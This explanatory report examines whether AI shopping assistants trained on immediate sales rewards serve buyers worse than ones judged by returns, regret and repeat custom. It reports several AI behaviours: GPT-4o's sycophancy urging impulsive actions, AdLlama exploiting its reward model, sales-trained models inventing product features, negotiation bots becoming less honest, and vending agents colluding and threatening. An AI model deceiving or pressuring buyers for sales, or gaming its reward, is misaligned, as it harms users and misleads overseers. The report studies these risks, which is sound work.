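# Immediate Conversions and Long-Run User Welfare as Training Rewards for AI Assistants

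## Why can a sale be a good result today and a bad one next month?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write a fitting reply to what a person types. People increasingly use them to decide what to buy. A shopper describes a need, the assistant compares products and suggests one, and the shopper may order it. The company that runs the assistant can record what happens after the suggestion and use that record to train the model. A training score based on what happens after the model's output, rather than on a judgement of the output itself, is called an outcome-based reward. For a shopping assistant, the obvious outcome to count is the conversion, an action that an advertiser or seller wants a user to take after seeing an ad or a recommendation, usually a purchase.

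A buyer can order a pair of shoes in minutes but may need weeks to find out whether it was a good idea, because the shoes have to arrive and be worn. User welfare here means how well off the user ends up by their own informed and considered judgement, after costs. Sales and welfare usually go together, since people mostly buy things they turn out to want. But an assistant can also raise sales in ways that don't help the buyer, such as rushing a decision or leaving out a drawback, and a reward for sales encourages those methods too.

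### How a score changes a model

Developers train an assistant in two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but no consistent way of answering. Post-training then teaches it how to answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its own procedure in May 2025, in a passage that the software developer Willison quotes. OpenAI fine-tunes the pre-trained model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and then runs "reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources".

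In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt and writes several answers, and a scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings so that answers scoring above the average become more likely and answers scoring below it become less likely. The process repeats with another prompt. The algorithm uses only the scores, not the reasons for them. If the phrase "only two left at this price" tends to appear in high-scoring answers, the model will write it more often, whether or not it is true.

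In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, which serves as the reward in training. The gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, from even odds when the scores are equal to near certainty when they are far apart. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person will read. The people whose choices it learns to predict usually judge an answer as they read it, before anyone has bought anything. An outcome-based reward replaces or supplements their judgment with what the shopper did, for example by giving one point if the shopper ordered and none if not.

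Developers usually combine several reward signals, and the balance between them matters. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, which included "urging impulsive actions" as well as flattery. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it said that this and other changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers had sensed that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it in A/B tests (trials that show different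 versions to different users). The case did not involve sales, but a purchase is also an immediate reaction, and here a mass-market assistant's answers got worse, by its developer's own account, after users' immediate reactions were added to the reward.

### What each stage of a purchase reveals

One assisted purchase leaves a trail of signals. The delays below are typical ones and vary a good deal between shops and products.

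| Stage | Delay after the answer | Signal | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | None | A rating from the user or a reward model | The assistant's developer |
| Click | Seconds or minutes | A click, which feeds the click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the item appeared) | The developer |
| Order | Minutes to days | A conversion | The seller, who may report it to the developer |
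| Delivery | Days | Acceptance, complaint or refusal | The seller and the carrier |
| Return window | Often two weeks to a month or more | A return, or none | The seller |
| Next visit | Weeks to months | Repeat custom, or churn (the customer stops using or paying for a service) | The seller for the shop, the developer for the assistant |

Delayed signals are evidence about a purchase that arrives days to months later, from the return window onwards. They generally reflect the user's welfare better than a click does, though none is a perfect measure. For example, a buyer who regrets a purchase may still keep it. Delayed signals are also harder to train on. The seller records a return weeks after the developer could have used the order for training, and the developer sees the return only if the seller shares it. By the customer's next visit, so much else has happened, such as a late parcel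 or a rival's discount, that a single answer from the assistant explains little of what the customer does.

### Two invented assistants

Two hypothetical shopping assistants, A and B, each advise 1,000 similar shoppers. A describes the products, including their drawbacks, and leaves the shopper to decide. B pushes the shopper to buy.

| | Plain assistant A | Pushy assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
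| Purchases | 80 | 100 |
| Returns | 4 | 30 |
| Kept purchases | 76 | 70 |

B made 100 sales to A's 80, but only 70 of B's customers kept their purchases, compared with 76 of A's. B's pushiness brought in 20 extra sales and 26 extra returns. Because the extra returns outnumbered the extra sales, B ended up with six fewer satisfied customers than A, if keeping the item is a fair sign of satisfaction. B may have steered people who would have bought something suitable towards something else.

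How soon A overtakes B depends on when the returns come in. Suppose they arrive evenly over 30 days. After two weeks, B has lost 14 of its sales and A about two, so B still leads by 86 to 78. A doesn't catch up until day 23. A company that scored its assistant on sales net of returns, but stopped counting returns after two weeks, would still pick B.

If the training reward is one point per order, answers in B's style average 0.10 points and answers in A's style 0.08, so training shifts the model towards B. If the reward is one point per purchase that the buyer keeps, B's style averages 0.070 and A's 0.076, so training shifts the model towards A. The second gap is less than a third the size of the first, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance variation in shoppers' behaviour. If the invented rates were the true ones, a company would need about 1,600 shoppers per assistant before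 the difference in sales reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. For the difference in kept purchases, which are the better measure but take longer to observe, it would need about 15,000, roughly nine times as many.

### How ChatGPT sells advertising

The commercial systems for recording conversions at scale around an AI assistant are recent. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to logged-in adults in the United States on the free and low-cost Go tiers (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). At first, advertisers paid for every thousand times an ad appeared. On 5 May, the company added cost-per-click bidding, in which the advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and opened a self-service portal for buying ads.

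OpenAI's announcement, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), also covered two tools for measuring what happens after someone clicks an ad. One is a pixel, a piece of code on the seller's website that reports a purchase or sign-up to OpenAI. The other, the Conversions API, lets the seller's computers send the same report directly. Advertisers receive totals and never see conversations. OpenAI wrote that such signals would help it build systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone". Its examples of outcomes were a purchase, a lead and a sign-up, all of which happen before the buyer has used the product.

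OpenAI then began rolling out conversion-based bidding in early June, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns*. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported the feature among a batch of updates on 3 August. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, explains that the advertiser picks one event, such as a purchase, and the system steers the ad towards people likely to produce that event. The advertiser still pays based on clicks or appearances, so the description MediaPost relayed, that advertisers pay only when the user buys, is wrong.

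The advertiser states how much a conversion is worth to it, and the system turns that figure into a bid by predicting how likely a conversion is. Suppose two sellers each value an order at $50, and the system expects 10% of clicks on one ad and 8% of clicks on the other to lead to an order. If the system multiplies the value by the likelihood, as is standard in such auctions, the bids are $5 and $4 per click. OpenAI also weighs ad quality and relevance, so the higher bid may not win. But the bids would be the same even if buyers returned 30% of orders from the first ad and 5% from the second, like the return rates of the two invented assistants.

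A seller who cared about returns would have trouble including them in a campaign's goal. OpenAI's technical documentation, *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, gives "order_created" as an example of an event to optimise for, and that event occurs when the customer orders. Each campaign can optimise for only one event, which must come from OpenAI's standard list, so a seller could not optimise for a custom event such as "order still with the customer after 30 days".

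The details of how OpenAI sells ads keep changing, but the direction has been steady. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that by 31 August advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year and campaigns that bid for clicks or outcomes had become the majority. In October, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) put ChatGPT's reach at 1.2 billion people a week. On 10 November, *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI was replacing two manual bid caps with targets for average cost.

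Advertisers also want to know whether an ad caused a purchase or merely came before it. When advertisers pay each time an ad appears, OpenAI's system can optimise for purchases by people who saw the ad but never clicked it, some of whom would surely have bought anyway. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of the October announcement, mentions work with outside measurement firms on geographic experiments, which typically run ads in some regions but not others and compare sales. In the early results it reports, WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer acquired than its benchmark for paid search, and 67% of the extra purchases at a wellness brand called Dose came from new customers. These results are useful to an advertiser, but neither includes a return rate, and an experiment that counts extra orders would count all 20 of B's extra sales, including any that ended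 in returns.

### The ad, its wording and the answer

A company with conversion data could use it to choose which ad appears, to improve the ad's text, or to train the assistant's answers. The evidence for each use is very different, though people often treat them as the same in public discussion.

OpenAI openly uses conversions to choose ads. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* reports that purchase data helps OpenAI's system learn which users and placements are likely to produce sales. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a post-trained language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidate ads, and an auction then determines the placement and price. A reward for conversions could therefore shape a language model inside the advertising system without changing the model that answers the user. The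 harm it could do there is limited to placing the wrong labelled ad under a reply.

Advertisers mostly decide how their ads are worded. OpenAI's documentation advises them to align their copy with the conversion goal, and anyone who runs two versions and keeps the one that sells more is already optimising text for sales without training a model. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced tools that write ads from a few prompts, and it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* presents as business-sponsored agents that a user can talk to after clicking an ad. These agents make ads and answers harder to tell apart, because the user asks questions in a conversation but the replies come from an agent that represents a seller. The seller has an obvious reason to judge that agent by sales.

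OpenAI has made explicit promises about ChatGPT's own answers. In January 2026, before the first ad ran, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) stated that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that the company optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. It also commits OpenAI to putting user trust and user experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI has repeated the promise about answers as the ad programme has grown. The system's reported design is at least partly consistent with that promise. EconoTimes reports that the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that generates replies, and that ads appear below the reply.

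Running ads on separate code keeps an auction from altering an answer while ChatGPT is writing it. But a model's habits come from earlier training, and two systems that run separately can still learn from the same data. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if its developer had tuned it to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI's promise, on its natural reading, rules out such tuning. There is no public evidence that the company trains ChatGPT's answers on conversions, but the assurance that it doesn't rests mainly on the company's own word.

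An assistant could drift towards B even without advertising money, because "most helpful" also has to be measured. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they come back over days, weeks or months. Return visits are a delayed signal, and an assistant that sells people things they send back might well lose some of those users. But someone who came to buy a blender and left having ordered one has done what they came for, whether A or B advised them, so the two look equally helpful at that moment. Researchers have already trained language models on clicks and sales in experiments, and a company that counts the order as success could use the same method.

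## What does a model learn when clicks or sales are its reward?

Meta trained a language model called AdLlama on clicks and tested it with tens of thousands of advertisers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which is part of the software that businesses use to buy ads on Facebook. An advertiser types an ad, the model suggests other wordings, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's earlier model for this job had learned by imitating rewritten ads that contractors and a larger language model had produced. AdLlama began as a copy of that model and then learned from what Facebook users clicked.

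### Turning clicks into a reward

Facebook advertisers often run several wordings of the same ad with the same picture, title and target audience. If one wording gets more clicks per view than another, the wording is the likely reason. Jiang and colleagues gathered about 7 million such pairs of human-written texts and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the better one. Facebook had shown each text at least 2,000 times.

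They then fitted a reward model to the pairs, much as in RLHF, except that the clicks of thousands of users took the place of a rater's choice. As before, the gap *d* between two texts' scores sets the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is better:

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

A one-point lead in the reward model's score, for example, corresponds to a 73% chance of being the better text. On new pairs, the model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This signal is weak partly because click-through rates are noisy. A text that 3% of viewers click gets about 60 clicks in 2,000 views, and luck typically moves that count by about eight in either direction.

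Purchases would have been even noisier. Jiang and colleagues describe the click-through rate as a proxy metric (a single short-run measure that may indicate a later outcome) for the conversion rate, which they call the true goal. They settled for clicks because purchases were too sparse. If one click in 20 led to a purchase, those 2,000 views would produce three purchases, and luck would move that number by nearly two, so ranking two wordings on such counts would be close to guesswork.

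With the reward model in place, reinforcement learning adjusted AdLlama to raise the average value of this quantity, where *x* is the advertiser's original ad and *y* is the model's rewording:

score(*x*, *y*) − β × drift − α × length(*y*)

The score comes from the reward model. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If the new model has become ten times as likely to write a certain text, the drift penalty for writing it is 2.3β, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. This penalty keeps the model close to ordinary ad copy, the kind of text on which the reward model learned to give meaningful scores. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long. The developers choose the weights β and α.

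Even with both penalties, the score kept rising after the writing had started to get worse. With too many training steps, the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The authors thought the model was probably exploiting flaws in the reward model. They therefore chose a version from earlier in training, using a second reward model fitted to different data and a small round of human ratings, so a system meant to learn from clicks still needed people to read its output and help decide when to stop training.

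### What the click test measured

The trial ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296), though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The rate covered all the ads an advertiser created to prompt an immediate response, including any that used none of the model's suggestions, so the effect on ads that used the model's text may well be larger. Advertisers also seem to have liked the suggestions, since those with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations.

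The reward did not include later satisfaction, and the trial did not measure it. Jiang and colleagues also didn't track purchases or returns, or compare the accuracy of the two models' claims. The rise in click-through could therefore have come from clearer product descriptions or from exaggerated claims in the new ads.

An advertiser also had to select each text before any Facebook user saw it. Advertisers know their products and can reject a false claim. A shopping assistant's answer goes straight to the shopper, so a model that had learned to exaggerate would face no such check.

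### Putting conversions in the reward

In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese search company Baidu trained a model to write the text of search ads, using a reward closer to the sale. The main business reward is the predicted share of ad views that lead to both a click and a conversion. A separate model makes this prediction from the search query, the details of the ad and its wording, because a newly written ad has no sales record.

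The model writes five candidate ads for each search, and their scores also include rewards for variety and quality. The quality reward covers length, format, relevance and factual correctness, and penalises exaggerated or misleading claims. Wang and colleagues included it to keep the model from pursuing business goals "at the expense of basic content quality".

In live traffic, the finished system raised the conversion measure by 9.19% over Baidu's previous production model. The share of texts that passed Baidu's automated screen for risky or non-compliant advertising also rose, from 73% to 94%.

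Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some of the rewards to see what each reward contributed. The table gives their results after 150 training steps. Semantic quality combines correctness, relevance and risk control.

| Rewards in training | Predicted conversion | Semantic quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| Plus predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.211 |
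| Plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 | 0.894 |
| Plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties aimed at single words (the full system) | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.965 |

Adding the conversion reward multiplied predicted conversions by three and a half and cut semantic quality by a quarter. Rewarding quality as well restored it, but predicted conversions then fell from 0.320% to 0.184%. Much of the apparent sales gain had therefore depended on text that was less correct, less relevant or riskier, though we can't tell which from the combined score.

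These are predicted conversions, and nobody tested the conversion-only version on real users. Its ads might have sold more by misleading people, or they might only have raised the predictions without raising sales. Either way, the conversion reward alone did not protect quality, and Baidu had to reward quality separately.

The sample ads that Wang and colleagues print show how closely information and pressure can mix. For a search about correcting short-sightedness, the older ad tells parents to try an unnamed method at home for 15 minutes a day. The new one is more informative because it distinguishes mild from moderate cases and suggests a different approach for each. But its headline, "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction", also adds a deadline. If the new ad converts better, the reward won't show which of the two changes caused the improvement.

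### Looking for deception directly

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether a model that learns to sell also starts making false claims. They gave a language model the Amazon description of an electronics product and asked for a one-paragraph sales pitch that stayed true to it. The model wrote two pitches for each product. Twenty simulated shoppers read both, and each had to choose which one to buy from. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, another language model, played all the shoppers, taking on a different character for each (one sample character is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*).

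El and Zou used the shoppers' choices to train models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model to imitate the more popular one, including the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each shopper had thought about the two pitches. They applied both methods to Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two open models with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) each. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each pitch involved an unfair or deceptive commercial practice.

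| Model and training method | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

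In their abstract, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two numbers appear to come from different training runs. The 6.3% matches Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% is for Llama after text feedback, when the sales figure was 5.9. The sales figures are the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of simulated shoppers' choices exceeded 50%. Total sales could not change, because every shopper had to buy one of the two offers.

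The relative increases also make small changes look large. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, so the 14.0% rise means that GPT-4o flagged about 27 pitches instead of about 23. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the whole difference came from one pass. In each of the other two, it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. Qwen is also a poor example of a model gaining sales by being less honest, because its misrepresentation rose while its pitches barely sold any better.

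El and Zou's other experiments strengthen the evidence. They repeated the training with shoppers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. For Llama with text feedback, misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it was higher in all three passes after training than in any pass before it. Across both kinds of shopper, average misrepresentation increased in all eight combinations of model and method. The increase is therefore fairly consistent, but even the largest is only about one extra misleading pitch per hundred.

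In one of the printed pitches, for a watch case, the model after text feedback described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated shoppers chose between pitches and never received a product, so an invented feature could win a sale without risking a return. A real buyer would find out on delivery, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated information.

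The study also tested the better-selling pitches on people, who compared descriptions of 49 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the text-feedback Llama's version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, close to its simulated result. The reported p-value, 0.00016, treats all 925 answers as independent even though they came from 38 people, so it probably overstates the certainty. The experiment supports the claim that simulated shoppers can train a model to appeal to real ones, but it doesn't test whether those people would have been happy with what they bought.

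Like *Moloch's Bargain*, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) finds a modest effect. The deception rate was 21% before training, rose to 23–25% after training that favoured the business's interests, and fell to 17–18% after training that favoured honesty. A short reinforcement learning run of 50 steps produced no clear change. The reward seems to push behaviour in the expected direction, though not always by much.

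### When the reward is profit

The effects are larger when a model bargains over the price. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of language models haggle over everyday goods such as rice and soap. Suppose the buyer can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00. Both gain from any price in between, and they bargain over how to split the $1.00 difference. In each round, both name a price and send a message. If the buyer's bid meets or exceeds the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint.

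The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as a seller, with its share of the gain as the reward. It was given the buyer's limit, while the untrained buyer was not given the seller's. Depending on the algorithm, training raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the available gain, which would be 35 or 47 cents in the rice example. In the 47% case, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money by trading.

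Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated the messages for honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the speaker's interest). The trained seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. Training the model as a buyer lowered its score by 0.35 points. Nobody had rewarded deception, and the training included a penalty, like the one in AdLlama, for drifting from the original model.

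False statements were only part of the problem. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and left only the numbers, the trained seller still demanded high prices, but in one setting the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. The demands came from the training, and the messages seem to have helped get them accepted. A real shopper would probably walk away more readily than the untrained model that played the buyer. Each negotiation was also a one-off, so the experiment leaves out delayed signals, such as lost repeat business, that might restrain a real shop from overcharging.

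Some of this dishonesty exists before any training on sales. The five off-the-shelf models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all scored well below the middle of the honesty scale when they knew something the other side did not. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, with instructions to make a profit but none about honesty. Of the models' 2,583 emails to one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. These emails went to rivals, not customers, but they are still a reason to compare a sales-trained model with the same model before training, as El and Zou did, rather than attribute all its bad behavior to the reward.

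### More sales without more returns

Evidence from real shops is much more encouraging. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed randomised experiments on seven uses of generative AI at a large cross-border shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. They had detailed sales records for five of these uses, and for four they could also examine what happened after the purchase, counting returns for up to a year.

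| Use of AI | What the control group had | Change in sales | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% | No clear change in returns; positive reviews up 4.5%, on weak evidence |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% | No clear change |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | +2.1% | Returns down 3.9% |
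| Marketing notifications | Standard human-written messages | +1.6%, not statistically significant | Returns down 11.4% |
| Titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not statistically significant | No data |

The other two systems helped sellers to contest disputed payments and translated customer-service chats. The platform's own analysts reported improvements in both.

The extra sales came from more people buying, while the average amount per buyer stayed about the same. Newer and less active customers benefited most, which makes sense if the systems were helping people who found the site hard to use. Returns did not rise measurably in any of the four cases. Not everyone who regrets a purchase returns it, but a model that routinely sold unsuitable goods would probably have caused some increase in returns.

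The results vary in strength. The chatbot experiment had the largest effect on sales but included only about 3,000 buyers, so it could have missed a moderate rise in returns. Customers in its control group had no one to ask. The chatbot performed about as well as human agents when the platform compared them, which suggests that much of the 16.3% gain came from customers getting any answer at all. The fall in returns after marketing notifications is surprisingly large, because only about 40% of the treatment group received AI-written messages. If those messages caused the whole fall, returns among the people who received them must have fallen even more.

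The same pattern appeared in a randomised experiment on livestream shopping, where presenters demonstrate products on live video. Some viewers could use an AI assistant that answered questions in a chat while the presenter was busy. With the assistant, sales rose by 3.00% and the product return rate fell by 12.55%. The assistant sometimes interrupted the show, but shoppers felt better informed and more confident. The benefits were greatest for products they were unsure about.

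Kept purchases rose by more than sales did. Suppose viewers without the assistant placed 1,000 orders and returned 20% of them, keeping 800. With 3% more orders and a return rate 12.55% lower (17.5%), viewers would keep about 850, a gain of 6%, which is twice the rise in sales. The livestream assistant increased both sales and kept purchases, while the pushy assistant B in the earlier example increased sales but reduced kept purchases.

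### Why both findings can be right

The experiments in real shops compared shoppers who had an AI system with shoppers who had something else, often nothing. None compared a model with the same model after training on sales, so they did not test what happens when sales become a reward. Fang and colleagues describe systems that answered, translated and wrote, and do not mention any reward for sales. They say the platform had not fine-tuned the model behind the Google titles for advertising, and they suspect this is why it performed badly.

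An assistant can raise sales by informing people or by persuading them. Informing helps shoppers judge whether a product suits them, which wins some sales and loses others. Persuading makes them keener to buy whether or not it suits them. Fang and colleagues consider better information the most natural explanation for the search system's effect, because the system changed which products people found, not their descriptions. They think the chatbot, the descriptions and the notifications may have worked in both ways, but their data can't separate the two. The platform withheld the chat transcripts for privacy reasons, so nobody outside it could check whether the chatbot exaggerated.

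Training on sales could do harm even though AI assistants help on average. In an invented example, 1,000 shoppers are looking at a jacket that would suit half of them.

| | No assistant | Assistant that informs | The same assistant after training on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited shoppers who buy | 50 | 90 | 95 |
| Unsuited shoppers who buy | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Total sales | 100 | 115 | 140 |
| Unsuited share of sales | 50% | 22% | 32% |

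The informing assistant increases sales by 15% and halves the number of bad purchases, much as the livestream assistant raised sales and cut returns. Training on sales then adds 25 more sales, 20 of them to people the jacket doesn't suit. This second step resembles what El and Zou were looking for. Sales rise in both steps, so a company that tracks only sales would see steady progress.

Even the sales-trained assistant does better than no assistant. It sells 40% more, and a smaller share of its customers have reason to return the jacket. A shop that ran only that comparison would correctly conclude that its assistant was better than nothing, but it would miss the 20 bad purchases that the sales training had added. To find those, it would have to compare the assistant with the version from before the sales training.

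In El and Zou's simulated market, unlike in real shops, both pitches described the same product and every shopper had to buy. A pitch could not help anyone decide against a purchase or find something more suitable, so sellers could compete only on persuasion. Real shoppers often lack basic facts, and supplying them can produce many sales without any deception. A model trained on real sales would probably learn both to inform and to persuade. How much it learned of each would depend on how much useful information shoppers still lacked and whether the reward penalized false claims.

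### When a sale is good evidence of help

Conversions are a more trustworthy reward when the model can do little to win one except find the right product. Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, uses a model to suggest search phrases on its home page. A suggested phrase makes no claims about a product, and a bad one mostly wastes a few seconds. Clicks on the suggestions contribute to the model's reward, and the model updates daily. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that in a thirty-day test, the new system increased the orders credited to its suggestions by 10.31% and the share of users who came back within seven days by 3.73%. The test compared the whole system with an older one, so the gains can't all be attributed to the reward. Still, a system that learned from clicks increased both sales and return visits.

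Purchases can also teach a model which products to recommend. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), training on purchase outcomes improved a shopping agent's scores on standard measures of product ranking. Those measures usually treat the item the shopper bought as the right answer, so a product the shopper bought and later regretted would also count as correct.

Rewarding a model for its own profit as a seller can also encourage it to match products with the buyers who value them most. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a model that negotiated with several buyers over several products. General-purpose models tended to agree to deals early. The trained model learned to find out how much each buyer valued each product and more often sold it to someone who valued it highly, although matching was not part of the reward. But a seller who knows what a product is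 worth to a buyer also knows how much it can charge, and the trained model was better at capturing that value for itself.

Taobao also has a conversational shopping agent, which answers more than 100,000 queries a day and could mislead shoppers far more than a search suggestion could. *E-GenRM* (2026) describes rewarding the agent for the judged quality of its answers instead of for sales. In a 14-day test, user satisfaction rose by 2.33 percentage points and the rate of effective assistance by 1.39 points. The reported results don't include returns, so they don't measure how the purchases turned out.

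## What do returns, regret surveys, churn and repeat custom measure?

To learn how an assistant's recommendations turned out, a company can count returns, ask buyers whether they regret their purchases, and track which customers leave and which come back. Each of these signals can make a bad purchase look good or a good one look bad.

| Signal | What the company records | Usual delay | How a bad purchase can look good | How a good purchase can look bad | Link to one answer |
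|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | An item sent back for a refund | Days to weeks | The buyer can't face the effort and keeps it | The buyer ordered two sizes, planning to keep one | Fairly close, if the seller shares the record |
| Regret survey | A buyer's reply to a question | Whenever the company asks | The buyer never hears of a better option | Bad luck spoils a sensible choice | Close, for buyers who reply |
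| Churn | A customer who stops buying or cancels | Months | The customer stays out of habit | The customer leaves for an unrelated reason | Very weak |
| Repeat custom | Another order or visit | Weeks to years | The buyer comes back to replace a poor product | The product lasts ten years | Very weak |

### Returns

Returns are common enough to be a useful signal. According to the National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), American retailers expected customers to return 15.8% of that year's sales and 19.3% of online sales. These are estimates from 358 e-commerce staff at large retailers. The federation, a trade body, produced the report with Happy Returns, which handles returns for shops.

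A return belongs to a particular order, so it is easier to trace to an answer than most later events, but it is still an ambiguous sign of a bad recommendation. Suppose one recommendation in ten is bad, and buyers return half of the bad purchases and 8% of the good ones. A return then raises the chance that the recommendation was bad from 10% to 41%. That is a large update from one event, but most of the returned items were good recommendations, and half of the bad ones were never returned.

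Unhappy buyers keep things because returning them is a chore. The National Retail Federation also asked 2,006 shoppers to pick a "returns personality", and the most popular choice, at 42%, was "Keeps it, complains later". Everyone in the sample had returned an online purchase within the past year, so it excluded people who never return anything, whose dissatisfaction is the hardest to see. Some of these shoppers still picked the profile that "never returns anything", so the percentages are only a rough guide to behaviour.

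The effort of returning a product can change the return rate even when the products stay the same. *E-tailers’ Return Policies and the Legitimating Role of the Institutional Environment* reports that policies requiring more effort reduced returns in the United States but not in China. *Is returning a product worth my time* (2022) reports that drawing attention to the time a return takes can make shoppers less likely to make one. A shop could therefore lower its return rate by adding a line of text to its returns page, without improving anyone's purchase.

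Janakiraman and Ordóñez (2012), in *Effect of effort and deadlines on consumer product returns*, found that shorter return windows can increase returns under some conditions. Longer windows can likewise reduce returns. Ryan Freling, one of the researchers behind the finding on longer windows, suggests in destinationCRM's *Return Policies Affect Consumer Behavior* that people who live with a product for a while become attached to it or just forget to send it back. These explanations have opposite implications for welfare, because a buyer who has become attached to a product is content with it, while one who has forgotten about it has paid for something they don't use.

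Returns can also overstate dissatisfaction. Shoppers who are unsure of their size often order several and send back the rest, which retailers call bracketing. In the National Retail Federation's survey, 36% of shoppers admitted to bracketing, and retailers estimated that 23% of purchases included a bracketed item. The survey also found that 27% of shoppers admitted to returning something after wearing or using it. Retailers estimated that 9% of returns were fraudulent, such as sending back an empty box. None of this means that the shopper received bad advice. An assistant may be right to tell someone between sizes to order both, even though one will be sent back.

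These errors could widen or reverse the gap between the two invented assistants from the start of the report without changing their return counts. Plain assistant A made 80 sales and had 4 returns, while pushy assistant B made 100 sales and had 30. If the returns match the number of unhappy buyers, A had 76 satisfied customers and B had 70. If only half of the unhappy buyers sent their purchases back, A had 8 unhappy buyers and B had 60, which leaves 72 satisfied customers for A and 40 for B. But if every unhappy buyer returned the purchase, and 10 of B's 30 returns were spare sizes from customers who happily kept the other one, B had 80 satisfied customers and A had 76.

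A randomised comparison within one shop removes some of these problems, because both groups face the same fees, deadlines and forms. These can differ in comparisons across shops or years. The National Retail Federation's figure for returns rose from 8.1% of sales in 2019 to 16.6% in 2021, but disappointment with purchases is unlikely to have doubled in two years. During the pandemic, many retailers offered free return shipping and longer return windows to encourage online shopping. By contrast, 72% of retailers surveyed in 2025 had started charging for at least one return method within the past year. Among retailers that charged, 53% reported a lower return rate.

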